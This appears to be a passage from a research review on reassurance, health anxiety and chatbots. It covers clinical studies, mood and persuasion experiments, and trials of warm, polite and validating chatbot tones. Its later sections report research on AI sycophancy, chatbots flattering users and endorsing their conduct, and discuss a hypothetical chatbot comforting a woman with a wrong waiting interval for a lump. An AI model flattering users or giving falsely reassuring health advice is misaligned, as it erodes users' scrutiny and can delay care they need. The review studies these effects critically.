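In 2013 Rolfe and Burton reviewed 14 randomised trials of whether diagnostic tests reassure patients, with 3,828 participants who were unlikely to have a serious disease. TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* puts that likelihood at 0.5 to 3%. Three of the trials measured worry about illness and found no overall effect of testing (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.39). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval is wide enough to allow for a useful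 reduction in worry or a moderate increase. Testing seemed to reduce later visits to the doctor slightly, but only after Rolfe and Burton left out the trials with outlying results.

For many people, though, the worry does end. In *Satisfaction is not all*, an interview study of general practice patients, some described worries they had "almost forgotten" once the doctor had ruled out what they feared. One was a 73-year-old man with extra heartbeats who had thought he might need a pacemaker. The cycle occurs in some people with high health anxiety, and most of Lucock and colleagues' patients did not follow it.

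### Comfort and explanation over the following months

Coia and Morley's theory predicts that affective reassurance fades while cognitive reassurance lasts. The review by Pincus and colleagues found some support for this. Three high-quality studies linked affective reassurance to worse symptoms later, and four linked cognitive reassurance to better outcomes.

The back-pain study by Holt and colleagues was a more direct test, and its results were more mixed. At the start, 318 patients from 43 British general practices rated how their doctor had reassured them, and 142 of them reported on their recovery three months later. Holt and colleagues expected explanation to predict less disability, and comfort to predict only satisfaction and a short-lived sense of being able to cope. In the main analysis, which adjusted for other factors, neither predicted disability. Explicit affective reassurance,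 such as being told that everything would be fine, was associated with slightly less pain at three months, which the theory had not predicted. It is unclear how explanation related to pain, because the results section links it to less pain and the discussion section links it to more.

Explicit comfort may also affect some patients differently from others. Among patients with several psychological risk factors, such as anxiety or fear of moving, those who reported receiving more of it were more depressed three months later, while the opposite was true of the other patients. The difference disappeared when the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, so the evidence for it is weak. But it is consistent with the results from the cancer clinics, where general comfort seemed to work worst for the most anxious patients.

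How able patients felt to cope after the consultation had almost no correlation with their pain, disability, depression or anxiety three months later. If the same is true of chatbots, asking users right after an answer whether it helped would do little to predict how they are a few weeks later.

The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes a study by Petrie and colleagues of people having a test for chest pain. Some discussed beforehand what a normal result would mean, some received a pamphlet, and a control group had neither. After the test, their average reassurance scores were 42.0, 39.2 and 35.8 respectively, and the advantage of discussion lasted at least a month. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, a pilot trial in another chest pain clinic, found no consistent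 difference between a discussion and a pamphlet. After six months, 49% of the discussion group and 58% of the pamphlet group counted as reassured. So reassurance can last for months, but the evidence that discussion works better than a pamphlet is mixed.

### A source that never tires of the question

If a woman keeps asking her sister about a lump, her sister will eventually lose patience and tell her to see a doctor. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that such limits normally restrain reassurance seeking, and that chatbots remove them. A chatbot replies within seconds, at any hour, to the exact fear she has typed, and she can reword the question until the answer feels certain enough.

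Their concern comes from exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for OCD. Patients face something they fear without carrying out the compulsion that usually relieves it, which gives them time to learn that the disaster they expect does not happen. An instant answer ends the uncertainty before they can learn this. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. They expect the effect to vary by product, since a chatbot that hedges gives less certainty than one that doesn't. A relative who always answered immediately and with certainty would do the same harm.

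Chatbots may attract some people because they are private. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Parsons and colleagues, which suggests that people turn to others for emotional support and to the internet when they feel ashamed or fear judgement. Someone embarrassed to show a doctor the same mole for the third time might find it easier to ask a chatbot.

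First-hand accounts show that some people use chatbots to seek reassurance compulsively. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, of which 31 described compulsions that involved AI. One person had started asking ChatGPT for reassurance instead of friends, and suspected that the friends mistook the change for recovery. Others wrote that they wanted to stop and couldn't, and one wondered whether the habit was making the anxiety worse. But another said that reassurance from AI always helped to end a spiral of obsessive thoughts, and one reported that ChatGPT had started refusing to give reassurance. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and coded them alone, so the figure of 31 doesn't measure how common the habit is among people with OCD.

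*Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, a 2026 interview study, includes a similar account about online content in general. One participant spent hours every day researching diet and health after a video linked a favourite food to liver disease.

Surveys measure these habits in more people, but most question them only once. Eichenberg and Schott (2019), in *Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms*, surveyed 471 users of German-language health forums. In the previous year, 76% of those with symptoms of hypochondria had looked up symptoms more than ten times, compared with about 36% of the others. Those with symptoms of hypochondria also thought they were more likely to search again after reading health information online. The survey predates ChatGPT, and people with more symptoms to worry about may have had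 more reason to search. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, a 2026 survey, found that students who depended more on chatbots were more anxious, but anxiety could have caused the dependence.

None of this work tracks how much each answer calms health-anxious chatbot users and how soon they ask again. Based on the clinical studies, relief from a chatbot would probably also fade quickly in highly health-anxious people. It is reasonable to predict that easy access would then make them ask more often over the following months, but this still needs testing.

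Zaboski and colleagues suggest distinguishing useful repetition from reassurance seeking by asking how the person knew when to stop. If the woman wants to know how soon someone should examine a lump, she can stop once she finds the recommended interval in a reliable source. If she is trying to feel calm, she stops when an answer feels right and starts again when the feeling wears off.

### When the reassurance is wrong

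Most of the people in these clinical studies had little wrong with them or had cancer that was in remission. Lucock and colleagues excluded the ten patients whose results did not allow the doctor to reassure them. Lasting relief was therefore a good outcome. It would be dangerous for someone who has a lump that needs examining within two weeks but has read that she can wait three months.

People with little health anxiety may be more vulnerable to a falsely reassuring answer than highly anxious people, which is the reverse of the usual view. Someone with little health anxiety who asks about a lump may believe the answer, feel better, and not think about the lump again for weeks. A highly anxious person may doubt the answer by the next day, and although her doubt has nothing to do with the error in it, she could still see a doctor in time as a result. Eichenberg and Schott's respondents with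 symptoms of hypochondria reported seeing a doctor more often after searching online.

But when her doubt returns, it protects her only if she sees someone who can examine the lump, rather than just asking the chatbot again. Some people with severe health anxiety also avoid doctors, and *Illness anxiety disorder*, a 2025 interview study, notes a lack of research on why. A chatbot could comfort them without the risk of bad news that comes with an examination.

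The woman might delay care by not booking an appointment, cancelling one she already has, or ignoring new pain because the chatbot has already explained the lump. More than a quarter of the AI users in the Polish survey had given up a visit because of AI advice. Some were presumably right to stay at home, so the figure does not show how many missed care they needed.

Waiting doesn't prove that someone is relieved, either. The woman could stay frightened for the whole three months and wait only because she thinks those are the rules. The wrong interval would then have delayed her care without reassuring her.

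### Why fewer questions can mean success or harm

Health researchers often treat fewer repeat visits as a sign that reassurance worked. The Incidental Economist, a health research blog, quotes Traeger and colleagues, who reviewed back-pain studies and estimated that doctors need to give structured education to 17 patients to prevent one later visit. Rolfe and Burton's comparable figure for diagnostic tests was 20. The patients they studied were unlikely to have serious disease, so most of the visits that testing prevented were probably unnecessary.

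People who ask chatbots about symptoms are a more mixed group, and a fall in visits is harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a lump and 20 need to see a doctor within two weeks. With the chatbot's original answer, 300 book promptly, including 16 of those 20. The company then tries two new versions, and each reduces prompt bookings by a third.

| Answer | People who book promptly | Of the 20 who need to | Of the 980 who don't |
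|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 16 | 284 |
| Clearer explanation | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| More comforting, with a wrong interval | 200 | 8 | 192 |

The clearer explanation prevents 100 unnecessary appointments without delaying care for anyone who needs it. The comforting version prevents almost as many but delays care for eight people who need it. Anyone who counted only the total number of appointments would rate the two versions equally.

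Follow-up questions to the chatbot are just as ambiguous. The woman may stop asking because she has understood the answer, because a doctor has examined the lump, because she is waiting for the wrong length of time, or because she is asking elsewhere. Zaboski and colleagues warn that patients who stop asking a chatbot for reassurance may turn to search engines, forums or relatives instead, as Barkhuff's poster had moved from friends to ChatGPT. More questions can be a good sign if she is asking where the three-month figure came from.

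## Whether relief makes people less careful

We cannot tell from counts of questions and appointments whether relief itself makes the woman with the lump less careful. Experimental psychologists have come closer to an answer by changing how people feel and then giving them something to judge. Most of their experiments predate chatbots and deal with persuasion or requests for help rather than medical facts. They are relevant to whether a reassuring answer makes people less careful by changing how they feel, rather than through its tone.

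### Good moods and weak arguments

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their feelings as information. Someone judging a complicated matter may ask herself how she feels about it, and may mistake a mood that has another cause for a reaction to the matter. In their best-known study, from 1983, people interviewed by phone on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives than people interviewed on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then blamed the rain for their mood.

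Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990), in *Mood and persuasion*, apply the idea to mental effort. People take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong and examine the details, but when a good mood suggests that all is well, they rely on shortcuts unless they have some other reason to make an effort. On this account, the woman feels better after the first lines of the answer, takes the feeling as a sign that she is safe, and reads the sentence about three months less critically than she would have before.

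The central test was an experiment by Bless and colleagues with 87 female students at a German university. The students spent 15 minutes writing about a pleasant or an unpleasant event in their lives, then heard a recording that gave either strong or weak arguments for raising student fees. The researchers told some students the study was about language comprehension and told the others to pay attention to the quality of the arguments. Afterwards the students recommended a fee. Students who had heard no recording recommended an average of 48.44 Deutschmarks.

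| Mood and instruction | After strong arguments | After weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Good mood, study "about language" | 51.11 | 56.43 |
| Bad mood, study "about language" | 54.00 | 48.75 |
| Good mood, told to judge the arguments | 53.98 | 47.78 |
| Bad mood, told to judge the arguments | 59.29 | 45.63 |

When students thought the study was about language, those in a bad mood raised the fee only after strong arguments, while weak arguments persuaded those in a good mood at least as much as strong ones did. But when asked how convincing the arguments were, students in both moods rated the weak ones lower, averaging 3.5 out of 9, compared with 6.0 for the strong ones. The happy students could recognise a weak argument, but they didn't use that ability until asked. If chatbot users behave the same way, relief would leave the woman able to spot a poor answer but less likely to try.

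Other experiments have found the same pattern. *Mood State, Issue Involvement, and Argument Strength on Responses to Persuasive Appeals* reports it in 144 psychology students. Making the issue more relevant to the students did not change the result. This is some evidence against the idea that people stay alert whenever a matter concerns them, although few issues in a psychology laboratory can matter as much as finding a lump. *Affect and persuasion* reports that a good mood also reduced attention to cues surrounding a message, so a relieved reader might not notice that an answer names no source.

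A field experiment by Bohner was less conclusive. A stranger asked 52 users of a public telephone to let her go first. Some of them had just found a coin in the booth, which pretests had shown to improve people's mood. Among those who had not found a coin, 92% agreed when she gave a good reason and 39% when she gave none. Among those who had, the figures were 75% and 50%. The reason seemed to matter less to people who had found a coin, but this difference was not statistically significant.

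The weather study has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, discusses two later studies, designed differently from the original, in which people were no happier with their lives on sunny days. Their results cast doubt on how readily the weather influences people's judgments, but do not directly affect the experiments on weak arguments.

A bigger difficulty for the lump example is that the woman has all evening to read the answer. Diane Mackie and Leila Worth found that happy people failed to distinguish strong from weak arguments when they had just enough time to read a message once. When they could read for as long as they liked, they took longer than people in a neutral mood and did tell the arguments apart. Duane Wegener and colleagues later argued that happy people will read a message closely if they expect it to keep them happy, as a comforting answer might.

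The moods in these experiments were also mild, nothing like an evening of fear about cancer. Students who had relived an unpleasant event still rated their mood 6.1 out of 9, compared with 7.0 for those who had relived a pleasant one.

Finally, none of these experiments let people look anything up, and the woman would have to look up the interval to discover that it is wrong.

### Feeling certain

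Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton argued in 2001 that the effect of an emotion depends on how certain it makes people feel, as well as how pleasant it is. Anger and contentment, for example, come with a sense of knowing what is going on, while fear and hope do not. People who feel certain, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly, see less need to examine new information. In Tiedens and Linton's experiments, people feeling an emotion associated with certainty relied more on whether the writer of a persuasive message was an expert and paid less attention to the quality of the arguments.

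On this account, how carefully the woman checks the answer depends largely on how sure it leaves her. "This is a swollen gland" should make her less careful. "This is probably a swollen gland, but only an examination can tell" might calm her almost as much while leaving her hopeful rather than sure, and so still attentive. The account also implies that bad news can reduce scrutiny. If the chatbot convinced her that she had lymphoma, she would be likely to question the rest of its answer less, however miserable she felt.

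The evidence for this is mixed. In *Influences of Happy, Sad and Angry Moods*, 64 people in one of those moods saw strong or weak arguments for adding fluoride to drinking water. The quality of the arguments influenced the angry people most, the sad people less and the happy people least. Tiedens and Linton's account predicts instead that the angry people would pay less attention to quality than the sad people, because anger makes people feel certain and sadness generally doesn't.

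Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness and hope with risk judgments*, tested a closely related theory, which holds that the sense of certainty and control that comes with an emotion carries over into judgments of risk. They recruited 780 Americans to repeat three experiments from 2001. The theory held for optimism in general and about positive or ambiguous events, but not about negative events, the kind relevant to someone with a lump. Hope, which is pleasant but uncertain, did not fit the theory either.

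*Emotional Certainty and Health Communications*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, examines a situation more like the woman's. Three of its studies suggest that when a health threat is highly relevant to people, they process a message less well if they feel emotions that involve uncertainty. The proposed explanation is that people at risk tend to avoid information that could disturb their sense of security, and that feeling certain gives them the confidence to face it. If so, the woman might skim past the list of worrying signs when she is frightened and uncertain, even though she would read it if she felt steadier.

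### Fear followed by relief

Dolinski and Nawrat (1998), in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, studied how people behave when fear suddenly ends. In one of their five experiments, jaywalkers heard a police whistle, turned round and saw no police. They were then more willing to spend ten minutes outdoors on a cold day filling in a questionnaire than people who had crossed the street undisturbed.

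Another experiment tested the effect of relief separately from that of fear. High school students expected mild electric shocks in a learning task. After about two minutes, an experimenter told some of them they would be throwing darts instead. A young woman then asked each student to help with a charity event for an orphanage. The relieved students agreed most often. Those still expecting shocks agreed less often than a control group who had never expected any, so fear alone did not make students more likely to agree.

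Relieved people also seem to think less about what they are agreeing to. *Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) describes an experiment in which a collector asked jaywalkers for money and gave a real reason, no reason, or the empty reason that he had to collect as much as possible. People who had not heard a whistle rarely gave money for the empty reason, and many asked who was collecting and why. Those who had heard it gave more readily for the empty reason. They also asked hardly any questions when the request was odd, which is the closest this research comes to showing a loss of vigilance.

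Dolinski's explanation is that fear makes people stop what they are doing and watch for danger. When the danger vanishes, this response no longer fits, and people fall back on habits, such as agreeing to polite requests, until another response replaces it. In a later experiment, a man grabbed shoppers by the shoulder from behind. They turned and saw that he was blind, and he apologised. Of these shoppers, 53% then agreed to fill in a questionnaire, compared with 30% of shoppers he had not approached. When he also asked how long it was until a certain hour, which required a calculation, only 30% agreed. Relieved people also solved fewer arithmetic problems than frightened people or people in a neutral state.

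This account fits the first minute of the woman's chat better than the other two accounts do. She describes her fear, and within seconds the chatbot tells her that most such lumps are swollen glands or cysts. It immediately advises her to wait three months, while she may still be in the state Dolinski describes. Chatbots also often give a reason for their advice, and Dolinski and Szczucka found that adding a simple argument made relieved people even more compliant.

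But the comparison has weaknesses. The jaywalkers were no longer in danger, whereas the woman still has a lump, and hers could be harmful even though most are not. The researchers measured agreement to small favours, which is different from believing a medical statement. Dolinski also thinks the state is probably brief. It could explain why the woman accepts the interval when she reads it, but not why she still hasn't checked it a week later, unless she considers the matter settled by then.

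Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017), in *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants*, found that the effect may also depend on the person. They gave 120 students a questionnaire on need for closure, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. A young woman then came in holding a wallet and asked half of the students whether they had lost theirs. She asked all the students to help organise a university anniversary. Students who had been through the scare agreed more often overall, but the scare increased the number of hours they offered only if they had a high need for closure (regression coefficient of 2.14, against 0.11 for those with a low need).

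People who dislike uncertainty may therefore be the most ready to accept an instruction when they feel relieved. Studies have linked intolerance of uncertainty to cyberchondria, so a health-anxious reader might accept the three-month instruction immediately. If she then reacted like Lucock and colleagues' most anxious patients, she would doubt the whole answer by the next day.

Dolinski took part in most of this research, so independent tests are particularly useful. In a Dutch thesis, *There is More to Social Influence Techniques Than Meets the Ear*, Geertzema (2007) found that the effect depended on the combination of the requester's body language and whether people were in a thoughtful state of mind. Sudden relief may therefore not make people compliant in every situation.

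### Anxiety and bad advice

The opposing view is that fear impairs judgment, so a chatbot that calms a worried user could make them more likely to notice a mistake. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments in which anxious people were more likely to seek and rely on advice than people in a neutral state.

Some of these experiments tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. Participants did a writing task that either made them anxious or left them in a neutral state. They then estimated the number of coins in a jar, with either accurate or bad advice. People in a neutral state took more advice when they believed the adviser was very accurate, while anxious people tended to take it whether or not they believed this.

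Anxiety seems to have made people less willing to reject advice and less able to tell bad advice from good. If this applies to health questions, the woman is most vulnerable to bad advice before the chatbot has calmed her. The finding also fits Belton and colleagues' argument that high anxiety interferes with processing information. Even Schwarz and colleagues, who expect a mildly bad mood to make people more careful, note that distressing events can take up attention people need for other tasks.

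This is a serious objection to the second premise, but the experiments compared anxious people with people nobody had frightened. The woman will have been frightened and then calmed. The electric shock experiment suggests this difference matters, because the relieved students agreed to help more often than students who had never been afraid.

The calm participants also knew how accurate the adviser was supposed to be, and could use that to judge its advice. The woman has no such information about the sentence on three months.

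She may feel grateful as well as calm, and gratitude could make her less critical. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) reports two experiments in which people who felt grateful for an unrelated reason trusted advice more than people in a neutral state, while angry people trusted it less. Being more receptive made the grateful people's judgments more accurate, presumably because the advice was good. A grateful reader might be just as receptive to the wrong interval.

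Independent replication of both papers is especially important because Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after a misconduct investigation into other papers of hers. She denies falsifying data.

An adviser's kindness may also matter more to anxious people than to calm people. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* proposes that anxious people look for emotional support as well as information, and that a benevolent adviser can provide it. If so, a frightened reader would be especially open to a friendly chatbot even before its answer relieved her.

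### Moderate calm and complete relief

Both sides could be right if they are describing different degrees of relief. A woman whose worry falls from 10 out of 10 to 5 may think more clearly and still want to check what she has read. If it falls to 0, she may think just as clearly but see no reason to check. Schwarz and colleagues mention that arousal has a curved relationship with mental capacity, which fits the idea that a middle level is best. No experiment appears to have compared partial with complete relief in people reading health advice.

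The three accounts also disagree about what partial relief would do:

| The woman's state | Feelings as information | Certainty | Fear followed by relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened and unsure | Careful | Careful | No lapse |
| Calmer but still unsure | Less careful | Careful | A small lapse at most |
| Suddenly relieved and sure the lump is harmless | Least careful | Less careful | A short lapse |
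| Sure the lump is cancer | Careful | Less careful | No lapse |

Gino and colleagues' results suggest that the frightened woman would do worse than any of these accounts predicts. The certainty account is the most favourable to partial calm because it allows her to feel better without becoming less careful. However, it also has the most contradictory evidence.

People might sometimes check less for reasons that have little to do with emotion. Suppose the woman first thinks there is a 20% chance that the lump is serious, and the answer lowers this to 1%. If the interval matters only when the lump is serious, looking it up now seems worth a twentieth of what it did before, whatever her mood. Checking less would be sensible given what she believes. An answer that lowered her estimate without calming her could have the same effect, but a breathing exercise that calmed her as much as the original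 answer did would not.

### Emotion and reliance on AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed how worried people were about a symptom and then measured whether they noticed errors in a chatbot's answer. In a related study, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made diagnoses with the help of an AI system. The researchers varied the stakes rather than how people felt. They predicted that higher stakes would motivate people to think harder, so that they would take longer, diagnose more accurately, accept wrong advice less often and trust the AI less.

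By the same reasoning, an answer that convinced the woman she had little to lose would make her accept more wrong advice. But she could feel fairly calm about the lump and still understand that the date of her appointment matters. She would then have a reason to check the date without the fear that Gino and colleagues found damaging.

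## How a warm tone affects what users accept

A friendly tone might also make the woman with the lump less careful, even if she stays just as frightened. Researchers have tested this by changing the tone of a chatbot's answers and counting how many wrong ones people accept.

They have changed different things, though, which are easy to confuse. A warm answer sounds friendly ("I'm so glad you asked!"). A polite answer takes care not to offend ("With respect, ..."). A validating answer tells the woman she is in the right ("You were sensible not to rush to the doctor"), and a comforting one tries to make her feel better ("Try not to worry"). One answer can do all four, but they may affect her differently. None of the experiments below tested comfort on people who were worried about their health.

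### Warm answers to general-knowledge questions

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. The researchers randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave plausible but wrong answers to three of the questions. For example, it named Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primate animals to recognise themselves in a mirror. People could ask the chatbot more, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the sites they visited.

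The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones and kept the same facts. Each began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

A warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (an effect of 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030). Someone who would agree with 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would agree with about 58% of the warm one's.

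Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the same questions (−0.29, p = .347). This is possible because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with warmth cutting the odds of a correct answer by more than half or raising them by about a third.

### A general tendency to agree

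Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing, mainly when they are uncertain. When the chatbot is wrong, other sources contradict it, and its friendliness may lead uncertain users to believe it instead. If so, warmth should increase acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, which other sources are more likely to support.

The results give little sign that warmth makes users especially likely to accept wrong answers. For right answers, the effect of warmth was 0.66 (p = .057), almost the same as for wrong ones. The effects don't necessarily differ just because one p-value is slightly below the usual threshold of .05 and the other slightly above it. The gap between the effects is 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Yazan and colleagues did not test the difference directly. A general tendency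 to agree with a warm chatbot explains the figures more simply than a particular tendency to accept its errors.

In signal detection terms, this would mainly be a change in criterion. The user in the earlier example flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. With both effects of warmth applied, the same user would flag about 42% and 11%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) would fall only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.01, but their criterion would rise from 0.29 to 0.70, meaning they would be less inclined to flag any answer.

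If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, this user would miss 58 errors instead of 40, but would object to 103 correct answers instead of 180. That trade-off might be good for trivia questions, but it would be bad if the 18 additional missed errors included wrong advice about how soon to have a lump checked.

The effect is also uncertain. Yazan and colleagues included warmth in nine statistical models, and it was significant only in the model of agreement with wrong answers. When they analysed agreement with right and wrong answers together, the effect of warmth was 0.47 (p = .077).

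The study may underestimate the effect of warmth. The researchers measured participants' trust in chatbots after the quiz and adjusted for it in their statistical models. If the warm chatbot had raised that trust, the adjustment would have removed part of its effect. Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Comparing the warm chatbot with a cold one might have shown a larger difference.

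Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust its answers. Three said it had made them more trusting. The other four held it against the chatbot, including one who called it "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

The study did not measure anxiety, and its topic, which animals recognise themselves in mirrors, worries few people. If the effect is real, it probably comes from the warm tone rather than from relief from worry. The experiment can't show whether warmth would have more or less influence on a frightened person.

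### Warmth and visits to other sources

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people visited other sources, but most people were consistent across questions in whether they did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one site other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. People were no more likely to visit such sites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were less likely to if they trusted chatbots in general, and more likely to if they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

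Nearly three-quarters of people either always checked or never checked, so a change in tone had little room to affect checking. The estimated effect of warmth on visits to non-AI sites was −0.59, with a standard error of 0.88, so the study could easily have missed a large effect in either direction.

If the woman with the lump has similarly fixed habits, they may matter more than the chatbot's tone. But the experiment probably encouraged checking. Participants had just installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing, they had a search button in front of them, and they earned a small bonus for correct answers. Many people dropped out when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

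People who checked more non-AI sites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, for France, but many sources give 2000, for Estonia. Checking might be easier for the woman, since a health service's page on lumps could settle how soon she should see a doctor.

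### Polite answers and better detection

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave a quiz of 30 hard questions to 196 students at a university and a military academy in the United States. Of the students, 76 worked alone, 68 had a neutral chatbot and 52 had a polite one. The chatbot was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine, and each wrong answer matched one of the four options. After each question, the students learned whether their own answer was correct.

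The researchers made the polite answers by asking a chatbot to add politeness markers, such as "With respect", to the neutral ones. They expected the polite answers to make students more cautious, because they thought neutral wording could seem slightly rude and earlier research suggested that less polite automated systems could push people into relying on them.

Pak and colleagues report A′ and B″ rather than d′ and c because their data did not follow a bell curve. A′ measures sensitivity and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, a small but statistically significant difference. B″ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when users are more reluctant to accept the chatbot's answers. It was 0.10 with the neutral chatbot and 0.20 with the polite one.

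The published values probably understate the gain in sensitivity. They closely match what the standard formulas give for the share of all 30 questions on which students accepted a right answer (64% neutral, 62% polite) and the share on which they accepted a wrong one (25% and 20%). But the formulas require the share of right answers that students accepted and, separately, the share of wrong answers. Dividing by the 70% of questions on which the chatbot was right and the 30% on which it was wrong gives a clearer picture:

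| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 83% | 67% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| c | 1.17 | 0.82 |

The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from rounded group averages rather than from each student's answers. A higher c means fewer objections. On these figures, students with the polite chatbot rejected 33% of wrong answers, compared with 17% for the others, and rejected hardly any more right answers. They still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, even though they had seen the chatbot make mistakes.

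Students who used the polite chatbot also found the quiz more mentally demanding, but did not trust the chatbot significantly less. Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording made students pay more attention, possibly because it was unfamiliar.

Another possibility is that some of the polite answers sounded less certain. One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The neutral wrong answer stated flatly that it was Giancarlo Fabbroni, an Italian immigrant whom the researchers' chatbot had invented. The polite version began with "Records show" and ended by saying that his newly discovered role "warrants polite further inquiry". A student could reasonably take that as a hint that the story was doubtful. The benefit may therefore have come partly from hedging or odd phrasing rather than courtesy.

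### Why the two experiments can both be right

The two experiments differ in almost everything that might matter:

| | Yazan and colleagues | Pak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in tone | Enthusiasm, emotional words and emojis | Formal politeness |
| People with a chatbot | 199 adults | 120 students |
| Questions per person | 6 | 30 |
| Wrong chatbot answers | 50% | 30% |
| Feedback after each question | No | Yes |
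| Visits to other sources | Logged | Not measured |
| Wrong answers accepted | More with warmth | Fewer with politeness |

The difference in tone is probably the most important. The friendly "Amazing question!" may suggest goodwill and make people more accepting, while the careful "With respect" may suggest distance and make them more cautious. To confirm this, an experiment would have to vary warmth and politeness separately, on the same questions.

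Feedback may also have mattered, because Pak and colleagues' students soon learned that the chatbot made mistakes, which gave them a reason to examine later answers. Both groups received feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the difference between them, but politeness may improve detection only in people who already know that the chatbot makes errors. The woman with the lump gets no such warning, so unless she looks up the interval, she may not learn that three months was too long until a doctor examines her.

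A polite but unfriendly answer might therefore not protect her, and Pak and colleagues' results give no reason to think a warm one would. Whether training a chatbot to be warm makes its answers less accurate is a separate question.

### Validation and trust

Validation concerns what an answer says about the user, whatever its tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. In one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

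People whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. On scales from 0 to 7, they rated its capability 0.43 points higher and its integrity 0.45 points higher.

Another of the experiments, with 804 people, tested validation and warmth separately. Participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a response that was either validating or critical, and either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Validation again made people surer that they were right, but the warm style had no significant effect on how sure they were. This is some evidence against the idea that a warm tone makes people accept whatever a chatbot tells them. But people may hold on to a flattering view of their own behaviour whatever the tone, so the result may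 not apply to questions in which they have no such stake, such as which animal first recognised itself in a mirror.

The effect on trust matters for health questions because Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more agreed with more of their wrong answers and visited fewer outside sites. Suppose the woman has already put off seeing a doctor for a fortnight, and the chatbot tells her that this was sensible. She may then trust it more and be less inclined to look up the three months. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for them comes from different studies. Yazan and colleagues also studied trust as a general attitude to chatbots, not as a reaction to one validating answer.

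Cheng and colleagues compared validation with disapproval, so some of the difference in trust may have come from people trusting a chatbot less because it had criticised them. The researchers left out a neutral response because people often read neutrality as approval. Similarly, if the woman mentions that she has waited two weeks and the chatbot doesn't comment on it, she may conclude that waiting was fine.

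Flattery can also make people suspicious. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, describes users who noticed it and tested for it by comparing different chatbots or looking for inconsistencies. People who post about sycophancy are probably more alert to it than most, so the discussions don't show how many users react this way.

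### Friendliness, empathy and a social bond

Comforting answers often express empathy, which may affect trust differently from friendliness. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, then rate their trust on a seven-point scale. About half of them talked with a chatbot instructed to show different combinations of warmth and competence, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, the chatbot's cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) were varied in the same way.

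Competence had the largest effect, raising trust by 2.3 points between the minimal and maximal levels. Warmth raised trust by 0.6 points, and almost all of that increase came between the minimal and medium levels. Since Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot already seemed fairly warm, extra warmth may have done little to increase people's trust. Cognitive empathy raised trust by 0.5 points, and affective empathy had no detectable effect.

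If these results also hold for worried people, "I can see why a lump in your armpit would frighten you" might earn the woman's trust, while "I feel frightened for you" would not. But Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed errors, and people who trust a chatbot more can still check its answers just as carefully.

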